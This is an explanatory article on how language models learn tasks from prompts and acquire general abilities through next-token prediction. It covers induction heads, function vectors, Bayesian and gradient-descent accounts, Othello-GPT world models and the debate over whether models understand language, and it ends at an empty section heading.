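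GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Both models had post-training, so pretraining alone doesn't account for their improvement over GPT-3. Scores can't rise much above 93% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) documents such errors in a subset that researchers checked by hand. Frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, too narrow a range to rank them reliably, and Lee notes that AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

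## How can a model learn a task from its prompt?

A model can recognize a task from its training, or it can infer a new rule from the examples in the prompt. Researchers have found evidence of both, and the balance depends on the task, the size of the model and its training data. Either way, what the model learns from a prompt exists only in the vectors it computes while processing that prompt.

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from its prompt or recognizing tasks it had learned in training, and suspected that the answer varied by task. They thought GPT-3 probably learned some artificial tasks from scratch, such as unscrambling words. It had to learn translation in training, since a few examples can't supply the vocabulary of a language. Many tasks fall in between. For example, a model may already know a task in a different format, or know how to answer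 questions in general and take only the style from the prompt.

### Why the training objective rewards this skill

OpenAI didn't train GPT-3 specifically to learn from examples, but learning to predict ordinary documents teaches a similar skill. If a page has listed flour, eggs and sugar, it is probably a recipe, and a model that infers this can give "oven" a higher probability further down. This gives it a lower loss on later tokens than a model that uses only the last few words. Some documents also repeat a task, such as a glossary that pairs English words with French ones, where each line is a worked example for the next.

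Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned this idea into a theory. They assume that each document has a hidden concept, such as the conventions of a Wikipedia biography, which governs how the text continues. The model can't observe the concept, so the best prediction averages over all the possible ones and weights each by its probability given the prompt:

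p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum is over concepts, though Xie and colleagues write it as an integral. Each example in the prompt is evidence that updates the second factor by Bayes' rule.

Their example prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two concepts are possible. Under one, text follows a name with a nationality, and under the other, with an occupation. The occupation concept is nine times as common, but each example is ten times as probable under the nationality concept. The probability of "Polish" after "Marie Curie was" is 0.6 under the nationality concept and 0.02 under the occupation concept.

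| Examples in the prompt | Odds, nationality to occupation | Probability of nationality concept | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 10 to 9 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 100 to 9 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 9 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

The model had already learned from its training data that Curie was Polish, and the examples only indicate which fact about her should come next.

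A few-shot prompt is an odd document, because a real biography wouldn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that few-shot prompting can still work in a simplified setting. With enough examples, the prediction becomes as accurate as possible if each example provides more evidence about the concept than the unnatural jumps obscure. Longer examples help because the inputs, as well as the answers, provide evidence.

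They also trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt, except when the training data had only one concept or the test prompts came from concepts absent from the training data. Reordering four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, much as GPT-3 scored lower on LAMBADA with one example than with none. LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention layers, did better than the transformers, so learning from the prompt doesn't require attention.

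Real language models may be only roughly Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a 2024 study that found they violate the martingale property. A Bayesian predictor has this property when the order of the examples carries no information. It means that if the predictor extends the data with samples from its own predictions, its later predictions should stay the same on average.

### Induction heads

The Bayesian theory describes what a good predictor should output but not how a transformer computes it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed induction heads as a mechanism. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the context, the head raises the probability of B when A appears again.

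Suppose a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", and "Mrs" has just appeared again. For simplicity, treat each word as one token. The computation needs two heads in different layers:

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the next position. The vector at "Dursley" now records that "Mrs" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query at the new "Mrs" that matches positions whose previous token was "Mrs". The key at "Dursley" matches, so that position gets most of the attention.
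3. The head copies the value from that position, which raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token.

The same steps work for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. An n-gram table can't do this.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers at different points in training. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th token of a text. In models of many sizes, this drop was below 0.15 nats early in training, grew to about 0.4 nats between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither the increase nor induction heads, as expected if the mechanism needs two layers. When Olsson and colleagues changed the network so that each key could include information about the previous token, one-layer models improved as well.

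The best evidence is that removing the induction heads from small models without feed-forward blocks eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. As in-context learning improved, models became better at predicting repeated names in the opening of the first Harry Potter book but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". This worse prediction fits the mechanism, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

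The case is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues didn't remove heads from their largest models, so there they could show only that two changes happened at about the same time, from as few as 15 snapshots of training. Other mechanisms that combine several layers might have formed in the same period. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they did find induction heads that matched by meaning. One helped to translate between English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65% of this head's attention went to earlier lines of the same type.

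In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer and found that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length. If the context were twice as long, the head would therefore take about four times as long to form.

### Function vectors

A model can't give the opposite of a word just by copying earlier tokens, because the answer isn't in the prompt. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a few attention heads carry a compact representation of such a task. They called this representation a function vector.

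To find the heads, the researchers ran a model on many prompts with correct examples of a task and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which hid the task, and ran the model again, replacing one head's output at a time with its average from the correct prompts. They measured how much each replacement raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, they selected the ten heads with the largest effect across many tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs for that task.

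Todd and colleagues then added this vector to the model's running vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, capitals and translation into French. The averages include only questions the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples.

| Model | Prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
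| GPT-J | Only the question word | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | Examples with shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Only the question word | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Examples with shuffled answers | 52.3% | 96.5% |

A bare word doesn't indicate the task, so the low scores without the vector are unsurprising. The vector often worked in ordinary sentences too. When Todd and colleagues added the vector for opposites, GPT-J completed 'The word "x", means' with the opposite of x 55% of the time, up from 1.5%. Since one vector can largely replace the examples for tasks like these, the examples seem mainly to select an ability the model already has.

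### Which heads matter more?

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two mechanisms in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled up to 20% of the heads in each model by replacing their outputs with averages, then measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks.

Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling the heads that produce function vectors reduced few-shot accuracy more than disabling induction heads did, and the difference grew with model size. Few heads ranked in the top 2% for both function vectors and induction, but those near the top on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. They therefore repeated the test, sparing the strongest function-vector heads when they disabled induction heads and vice versa. In models with over a billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads then reduced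 few-shot accuracy no more than disabling random heads.

This conflicts less with the 2022 results than it seems to, because the 2022 study measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a document, while Yin and Steinhardt measured how well it does a task from examples. When they also measured the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters, though their lead shrank as the models grew.

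Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads, which are simpler, may still help function-vector heads develop. In the seven models whose training they followed, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and none did the reverse. Yin and Steinhardt didn't test their suggestion by blocking induction heads during training.

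Models still depend on induction heads when they have no known task to recognize. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences whose patterns they could learn only from the context. Removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse than before.

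### Does the network run a learning algorithm?

Artificial tasks also show that a transformer can learn something from its context that was not in its training data. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on number sequences instead of text. Each prompt listed inputs of 20 numbers with their outputs. A linear function produced each output by multiplying each number by a hidden weight and adding the results. The weights were new in every prompt.

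Twenty examples are just enough to determine the 20 weights. With that many, the network's error was 0.02, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of about 1. With 40 examples, it fell to 0.0006. That is close to the accuracy of least squares, the best standard method. Memorization can't explain this, because even the closest of the 32 million sets of weights used in training would have given an error of about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained networks that learned decision trees and small neural networks from their prompts.

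One possible explanation is that the network performs gradient descent, the method that trains networks, on the examples in its context. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, proved that a single attention layer can perform one step of it if the layer has no softmax. For a linear model with weight W, N examples (x, y) and learning rate η, one step changes the weight by:

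ΔW = −(η/N) × Σ (Wx − y)x

For example, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) fit y = 2x. If W starts at 0 and η = 0.2, the sum is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10, so W rises by (0.2/2) × 10 to 1. The prediction for an input of 3 is then 3, halfway to the correct answer of 6.

Attention gives the same result without changing any parameters. With a query of 3, keys of 1 and 2, and values of 2 and 4, the products of the query and the keys are 3 and 6. The weighted sum of the values is therefore 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and multiplying it by η/N = 0.1 gives a prediction of 3. A second layer can perform a second step, which moves the prediction to 4.5.

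When von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on linear problems, its predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers trained on these problems use a faster method that also accounts for how the gradient changes.

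Neither result shows that a language model works this way. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) point out that the networks in these experiments trained only on lists of examples, often of the same kind of problem as in the test. GPT-3 trained on ordinary text. They also object that the 2022 construction needs matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros, unlike those in LLaMA, a real language model. This objection is less convincing, because von Oswald and colleagues note that only certain products of the matrices have to match, and other matrices can give the same products.

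The order of the examples is better evidence on whether in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent. Order affects a language model because the causal mask lets each example influence only later positions, whereas standard gradient descent averages over all the examples regardless of order. Shen and colleagues compared the two methods on LLaMA-7B, using ten different orders of eight examples, and found that they differed in their sensitivity to order. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis. Von Oswald and colleagues had expected their own findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

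### Changing the labels

Another approach is to give a real language model misleading examples. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". If the model learns the task from these pairs, random labels should make its answers much less accurate. If it only has to recognize the task, random labels may have little effect, because the reviews and the two label words are enough to indicate what to do.

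*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that giving the examples in a prompt random labels barely reduced scores on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The set of possible labels, the kind of input text and the format mattered more. This fits the Bayesian account, in which the model infers the task from the inputs as well as the labels.

The result doesn't extend to every task. In experiments by Todd and colleagues, shuffling the example answers cut GPT-J's accuracy to 39% on questions it had answered correctly with correct examples. Those tasks have many possible answers, and a shuffled list that pairs "hot" with "small" gives little indication that the task is to find opposites.

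Random labels also give the model no rule to learn, so they can't show whether it could have learned one. Flipped labels are a more direct test. If every positive review is labeled "negative" and vice versa, a model that follows the examples will give the opposite answer from one that only recognizes the usual task. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested this on several model families, including GPT-3. Small models kept to the labels' usual meanings, while large models could follow the flipped examples. Large models were also better at using labels unrelated to the task, such as "foo" and "bar".

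*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that flipping the labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models perform significantly worse. Flipping the labels also changed how certain the models' predictions were, which wouldn't happen if the models ignored the labels.

Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to follow instructions strengthened both abilities, but it strengthened reliance on the usual meanings more.

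### How training data affects the balance

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) produced both kinds of behaviour in the same two-layer transformer by changing only the variety of its training data. They generated sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had its own table of probabilities for moving between ten states.

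With few chains in the training data, the network learned to identify which chain had produced a sequence and use the probabilities it had memorized for that chain, which failed on new chains. With many chains, it formed an induction head and estimated the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also worked on new chains. With an intermediate number of chains, it first learned the general method and later replaced it with memorization.

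Recognizing a known chain takes less context than estimating a whole table of probabilities, but the network has to store every chain in its parameters. This may explain why the networks that Xie and colleagues trained on five concepts failed on new ones, while those that Garg and colleagues trained on millions of functions succeeded. Web text contains both common tasks and many different rare patterns, so a model like GPT-3 may learn both methods.

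### A mechanism for new labels

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, November 2026) traces how three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn arbitrary labels. In a typical prompt, sentences about bad experiences carry the label "bar" and sentences about good ones carry "foo". Pretraining can't have taught the models these meanings.

About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence, such as "bad experience", into the vector at the label that follows it. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety heads in later layers compare its class with the classes stored at the labels. These later heads give most weight to the matching labels and copy those labels into the prediction. Gao and Gao describe these as induction heads that match a class instead of a token.

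They checked this by moving keys and values between nearly identical prompts. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt reverses the right answer. In one model, transferring only the values at the label positions in nine of its later layers produced 86% of this effect. When they replaced one example's sentence with one from the opposite class, the effect passed through the keys. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class and length made almost no difference.

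Two other groups of heads adjust the result. One detects whether any label has appeared more than once. If none has, the later heads attend to the start of the prompt and favour no label. The other group counteracts the model's bias towards the most recent label, which appears when the group is disabled.

This supports the idea from 2022 that large models use a looser form of induction. It also suggests that some of the disagreement over induction heads is about definitions, since Yin and Steinhardt counted only heads that copy repeated random tokens. The account covers sentence labelling with two labels and up to twelve examples, not instructions or longer tasks. When the labels were meaningful words, the mechanism explained the part of the prediction that reflected the examples but not the part that reflected the words' usual meanings.

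### Which account explains which finding

Several of these accounts can be right, because they explain different things. The Bayesian theory describes which predictions make sense, and the work on attention heads describes how a network computes them.

| Finding | Best current explanation |
|---|---|
| Names and phrases become easier to predict when they repeat | Induction heads |
| Random labels do little harm in classification | Bayesian recognition of a known task |
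| One example can be worse than none | Bayesian recognition, hampered by the prompt's unnatural format |
| Adding one vector can replace the examples | Function-vector heads |
| Models can use "foo" and "bar" as labels | Heads that match the class of a sentence |
| A transformer trained on linear functions can learn new ones | A learning algorithm inside the network, possibly related to gradient descent |

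The explanation for flipped labels is less settled. Gao and Gao found a possible cause in one family of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The heads that work against the most recent label also counteracted the labels' usual meanings, and did so more strongly in models that were better at following flipped labels. This is only a correlation, and these models are far smaller than GPT-3. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, still lists the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question.

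## Why does predicting text produce general abilities?

Text records the results of many activities, including arithmetic, translation and proof, so a model can't predict all of it well without producing the same results. General abilities therefore lower the loss, but this doesn't explain why a real network acquires them or which it acquires first. Several theories address these questions, and experiments have shown that some trained networks keep track of the situation behind the text they predict.

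### The argument

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) gives the example of a document that contains "2534 + 7261 =". A model that predicts only that a four-digit number comes next, with equal probability on all 9,000 of them, has a loss of 9.1 nats on the answer, 9795, while a model that can add has a loss close to zero. A method for adding works for all 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers and needs far fewer parameters than memorizing the answers would.

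The loss reaches its minimum only if the model's probabilities are right in every context, and many contexts require particular knowledge or skills. In the slides *Intuitions on language models*, Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, calls next-word prediction "massively multi-task learning". The table adapts some of Wei's examples.

| Skill | Text so far | Good prediction | Bad prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
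| Grammar | In my free time, I like to | code | banana |
| World knowledge | The capital of Azerbaijan is | Baku | London |
| Translation | The word for "pretty" in Spanish is | bonita | hola |
| Arithmetic | 3 + 8 + 4 = | 15 | 11 |
| Judging opinion | I was on the edge of my seat. The movie was | good | bad |
| Spatial reasoning | Zuko stood beside Iroh, who was making tea in the kitchen. Zuko left the | kitchen | store |

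Many tokens give a model nothing so useful to learn. Wei also cites a Wikipedia sentence saying that Joe Biden married Neilia Hunter, "a student". Predicting the comma after her name requires some knowledge of grammar, but little in the sentence helps predict "student".

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, described a harder case in 2023. Near the end of a detective novel, the detective gathers the suspects and announces the culprit, and the model must predict the name. With eight suspects, a model that gives each the same probability has a loss of 2.1 nats. A model has to connect clues from hundreds of pages to do much better. It might also do somewhat better by learning that the culprit is rarely the obvious suspect, so a lower loss on the name wouldn't prove that the model had followed the plot.

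### What the argument leaves open

The argument applies to a model whose loss is near the minimum, and real models are some way above it. A model can lower its loss in many ways, and a skill that seems important may contribute very little. If a four-digit sum appeared once in every million tokens, learning to add would lower the average loss by only 0.000009 nats. A small improvement in punctuation might lower it more. GPT-3 had only partly learned arithmetic and was reliable only for short sums.

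A model can achieve low loss with any method that produces the right predictions. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating cycles without knowing about gravity. A model might likewise find a method that works on ordinary text but fails elsewhere.

### Does lower loss carry over to new text?

A network could lower its training loss by memorizing, which would teach it no general skill. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining*, derived a limit on how much worse a trained decoder-only transformer can predict new text than the best possible network of the same design. Leaving out constants and several smaller terms, the limit is:

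√(parameters / training tokens) + √(1 / sequence length)

The proof assumes that training sequences are independent and that the connection between two tokens fades quickly with distance. The second assumption is doubtful for text such as a detective novel, where the ending can depend on details from the first chapter. The formula implies that larger models need more text, which agrees with the Chinchilla results. For GPT-3, however, the first term is √(175/300), or about 0.76, even before the constants are included, so the formula gives no useful guarantee for a model trained on so few tokens per parameter.

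Li and colleagues also trained small models on Chinese text. Halving the number of training sequences raised the test perplexity of a 29-million-parameter model from 1.49 to 3.17. Perplexity should rise with less training data, but the exact figures deserve little weight. The largest model, with 310 million parameters, reached a perplexity of 1.05, which would mean it gave almost every correct token a probability close to 1, and ordinary text isn't that predictable.

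### From prediction to classification

Even good prediction of new text doesn't guarantee success at a task. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, proved a connection for text classification. To classify a film review, one can add "This movie is" and compare the probabilities of words such as "good" and "boring". Saunshi and colleagues consider tasks that a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities would solve almost perfectly, with positive weights on words like "good" and negative weights on words like "boring". For such a task, they proved that:

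classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

Here ε is how far the model's loss is above the minimum, and τ is the classification loss that would remain with perfect probabilities. B is the largest weight on any word, which has to be large if the words that distinguish the classes are rare. γ is roughly the share of the pretraining text that resembles the task's text.

The proof has three steps:

1. The extra classification loss can't exceed the typical error in the weighted sum.
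2. In the worst case, all of the model's prediction errors fall on texts like those in the task, which multiplies the average squared error by up to 1/γ.
3. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits how far two sets of probabilities can differ when the KL divergence between them is small. It gives a squared error of at most 2B² times the excess loss.

The worst-case bound is too pessimistic to explain GPT-3's abilities. The corrected Chinchilla formula puts GPT-3's excess loss at about 0.19 nats. If B is 1 and the task resembles a thousandth of the pretraining text, the bound's square-root term is 19.5, whereas always answering zero gives a loss of 1 on a common measure of classification loss. Saunshi and colleagues also proved a tighter bound for models whose errors are spread more evenly.

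Their experiments support the basic idea better than the formula does. They took a small GPT-2 model, kept only its probabilities for about 30 relevant words, and fitted weights to them using labelled sentences from film reviews. This method correctly classified 82.6% of test sentences as positive or negative, and 85.4% with a prompt added. Fine-tuning the whole model with the prompt gave 92.3%. The next-word probabilities therefore already contained most of the information the task needed. But the theory covers only classification with fitted weights, not writing an essay or following a plain instruction.

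### Combining skills

Many tasks combine several skills. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) starts from a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Working out that "they" means the councilmen takes grammar, an understanding of "because", and some knowledge of demonstrations and city councils. A model that gives the councilmen and the demonstrators a probability of one half each has a loss of 0.69 nats on the question of who feared violence. A person's loss would be zero, so all of the model's loss is excess.

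This also explains how a small change in total loss can greatly change a model's abilities. Misunderstandings add only to the excess, the loss above the minimum that no model can avoid, and the excess is a small part of the total. With exponents like those in the 2022 Chinchilla formula, training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text roughly halves the excess.

Arora and Goyal's two main assumptions are that each passage requires a random set of skills and that a model's errors on questions about a passage closely track its excess loss. Because the skills are mixed at random, the model can't have high error rates on too many of them. A typical conclusion is that at least 80% of skills have an error rate of at most 16%.

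The result for combinations of skills comes from joining passages in random pairs. If a model makes mistakes on 5% of passages, it makes a mistake on at most 10% of the pairs, and each pair contains many random pairs of skills. The same mathematics then guarantees that the model handles pairs of skills at least as well as a model that makes mistakes on 10% of passages handles single skills. So each halving of the excess loss doubles the number of skills that a model can combine at a given level of reliability.

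With 10,000 basic skills, there are about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> possible combinations of four, over a thousand times the number of tokens GPT-3 trained on. A model that can handle even a tenth of these combinations must be able to handle many that were not in its training data.

However, Arora and Goyal take the scaling laws as given, including the fall in loss on text outside the training set. Their theory therefore works out what successful generalization implies for skills, but doesn't explain how the network generalizes. Much of their result also depends on the assumption about questions, which builds in a close connection between loss and comprehension.

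### Which abilities come first?

Michaud and colleagues proposed that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, such as facts or a method for adding, and they call these pieces quanta. In their theory, a network has either learned a piece or not, and it learns the most frequently useful pieces first. They also assume a power law, in which the k-th most frequently useful piece helps with a share of predictions proportional to k<sup>−(α+1)</sup>.

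After a network has learned n pieces, its excess loss comes from all those it hasn't learned. Adding up their shares gives:

excess loss ∝ n<sup>−α</sup>

If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, so the excess loss follows a power law in model size, as in the scaling laws. The network learns each piece suddenly, but there are so many pieces that the average loss falls smoothly. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured for model size, α = 0.076, a network would have to learn ten times as many pieces to cut its excess loss by 16%.

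Michaud and colleagues checked that this can happen on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some far more common than others. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether the number of 1s at three particular places in a 100-bit string was odd or even. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss followed a smooth power law.

The evidence from language models is mixed. In Pythia, a public series of models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens fell sharply at one model size, as the theory predicts for tokens that depend on a single piece of knowledge. On most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes. This could mean that most predictions draw on many pieces of knowledge, but that explanation makes the theory harder to test.

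The theory also predicts a data exponent of α / (α + 1). For α = 0.076 that is 0.071, below the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory also usually underestimates the exponent for training time.

In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the order in which language models learn different skills. They tested nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 points during training. The 91 tasks included simple ones, such as turning "run" into "running", and combinations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The models learned copying first, followed by simple changes to words, then finding facts in a passage and working out what pronouns refer to. Logic and simple world knowledge came later, and arithmetic with several steps was among the last. Models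 usually learned combined tasks after their parts. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical orders).

The similarity appeared only when Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned at a fixed accuracy, such as 80%. It disappeared when they used a fraction of each model's best score instead. The shared order may therefore partly reflect how hard the tasks are, since any model reaches 80% sooner on an easy task. The study does not directly support the idea that how often a skill is used determines when models learn it, because it did not count how often each skill is needed to predict text.

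### A board inside a game-playing model

Ordinary text makes it hard to test whether a network models the process behind its data, because nobody can write down the full state of the world that a document describes. A board game has an exact state that can be written down. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer GPT-style transformer on Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colours of the discs, which can change many times during a game.

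The network, called Othello-GPT, was trained only on lists of moves, such as "F4", from 20 million random games, with no information about the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

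The researchers then trained probes, small separate networks that take Othello-GPT's internal vectors as input and predict what is on each square. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, while a similar probe on an untrained network got about 26% wrong. The vectors therefore contained information about the board, but a probe alone can't show that the network uses it.

To test this, Li and colleagues changed the vectors to encode a slightly different board, with one disc's colour reversed. If the network uses this information, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. Its predictions did change to match that board, with an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves per position, compared with 2.68 for the unaltered predictions. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could reach.

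Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network's code was simpler than it had seemed. The network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. When discs were labelled this way, a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector identified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. Adding one vector was then enough to reverse a disc, with an average of 0.10 errors.

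Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's internal representation of the board explains only part of Othello-GPT's predictions. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to predict them. The network seems to use both the board and shortcuts, since altering its representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game.

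*MetaOthello* (2026) reports that researchers have found similar representations in models trained on chess games. These results show that next-token training can produce an internal model of an unseen state. Such a model is much easier to learn from these games than from ordinary text, because the moves completely determine the board and the rules are few.

### Planning a rhyme

A language model that predicts one word at a time can also write rhyming couplets, which usually require a poet to think of the second rhyme before finishing the line. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal vectors represented "rabbit", the word that would end it. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model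 wrote a different line ending in "habit".

*The Cathedral and the Stones* by Machine Pareidolia, which summarizes both studies, reports that Maar and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of planning in several families of models, including models with only 1 billion parameters. Adding a vector for a particular rhyme at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

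Next-token training can reward this kind of planning. People who write verse choose the words in the middle of a line to fit its ending, so a model that anticipates the ending can predict the middle better. The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku can't show that pretraining alone produced the ability, because the model had also gone through post-training.

### Does the model understand what it predicts?

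Some linguists and computer scientists deny that prediction could teach a model what language means. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. Text contains only the words. Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands and eventually learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. A bear then attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus couldn't give useful help, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

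*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave this view its best-known name. The paper describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to probability, without reference to meaning.

If "stitching together" means that a model can only repeat combinations from its training text, the claim can be tested, and the evidence is against it. GPT-3 solved most of the three-digit additions in its test, and a search of its training text found almost none of them. Othello-GPT handled openings that were missing from its training data. The octopus also had much less text to learn from than GPT-3, whose training data contained many descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons.

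Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that calling a model "just a next-token predictor" confuses the goal of training with the computation that training produces. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about either. This comparison shows that a simple training goal doesn't rule out complex thought, but it isn't evidence that such thought occurs. The post also describes how Claude predicts line breaks with a method that the training objective doesn't specify. The model represents its position in the line as a point on a spiral-like curve in six dimensions, and compares positions by rotating the curve.

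Some evidence also suggests that text-only models learn relationships found outside language. Researchers can give images to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model, then compare which items each model represents as most similar. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) did this for many language models. The 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-72B shared about 15% of each item's ten nearest neighbours with a vision model, compared with around 1% expected by chance.

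Balestriero and LeCun consider next-token prediction an inefficient way to reach this agreement. They trained a text model with 109 million parameters to give similar vectors to different descriptions of the same scene, and it reached 18% agreement. On the same text, this method needed 42 times fewer training samples than next-token prediction to reach the same level of agreement. They suggest that predicting the rest of a document also requires a model to represent its style and word choice, which have no counterpart in an image.

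The best evidence on the sceptical side comes from physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it accurately predicted the planets' future positions. They then fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The orbits follow Newton's law of gravitation, but the search produced a nonsensical law, and different laws for different samples of solar systems.

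The orbit result is consistent with the Othello results. Othello-GPT needed something close to a representation of the board to predict legal moves reliably, but a model can predict an orbit from its shape and the planet's recent positions without calculating any forces, so training didn't favour learning Newton's law. A single law would be more useful if the model had to predict orbits, falling objects and tides together. Web text is far more varied than a set of orbits, but whether it is varied enough to favour deep principles over a large collection of shortcuts probably depends on the subject.

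Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *MetaOthello* uses "world model" for an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state behind the data. Othello-GPT has a world model in this sense, and the orbit model may too, since positions and speeds are enough to describe the state. A model can meet this definition without representing the general laws that govern how the state changes. If meaning requires an intention to communicate, as Bender and Koller argue, no experiment on a model's representation of a board or a planet can settle whether the model understands language.

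### Does imitation stop at the human level?

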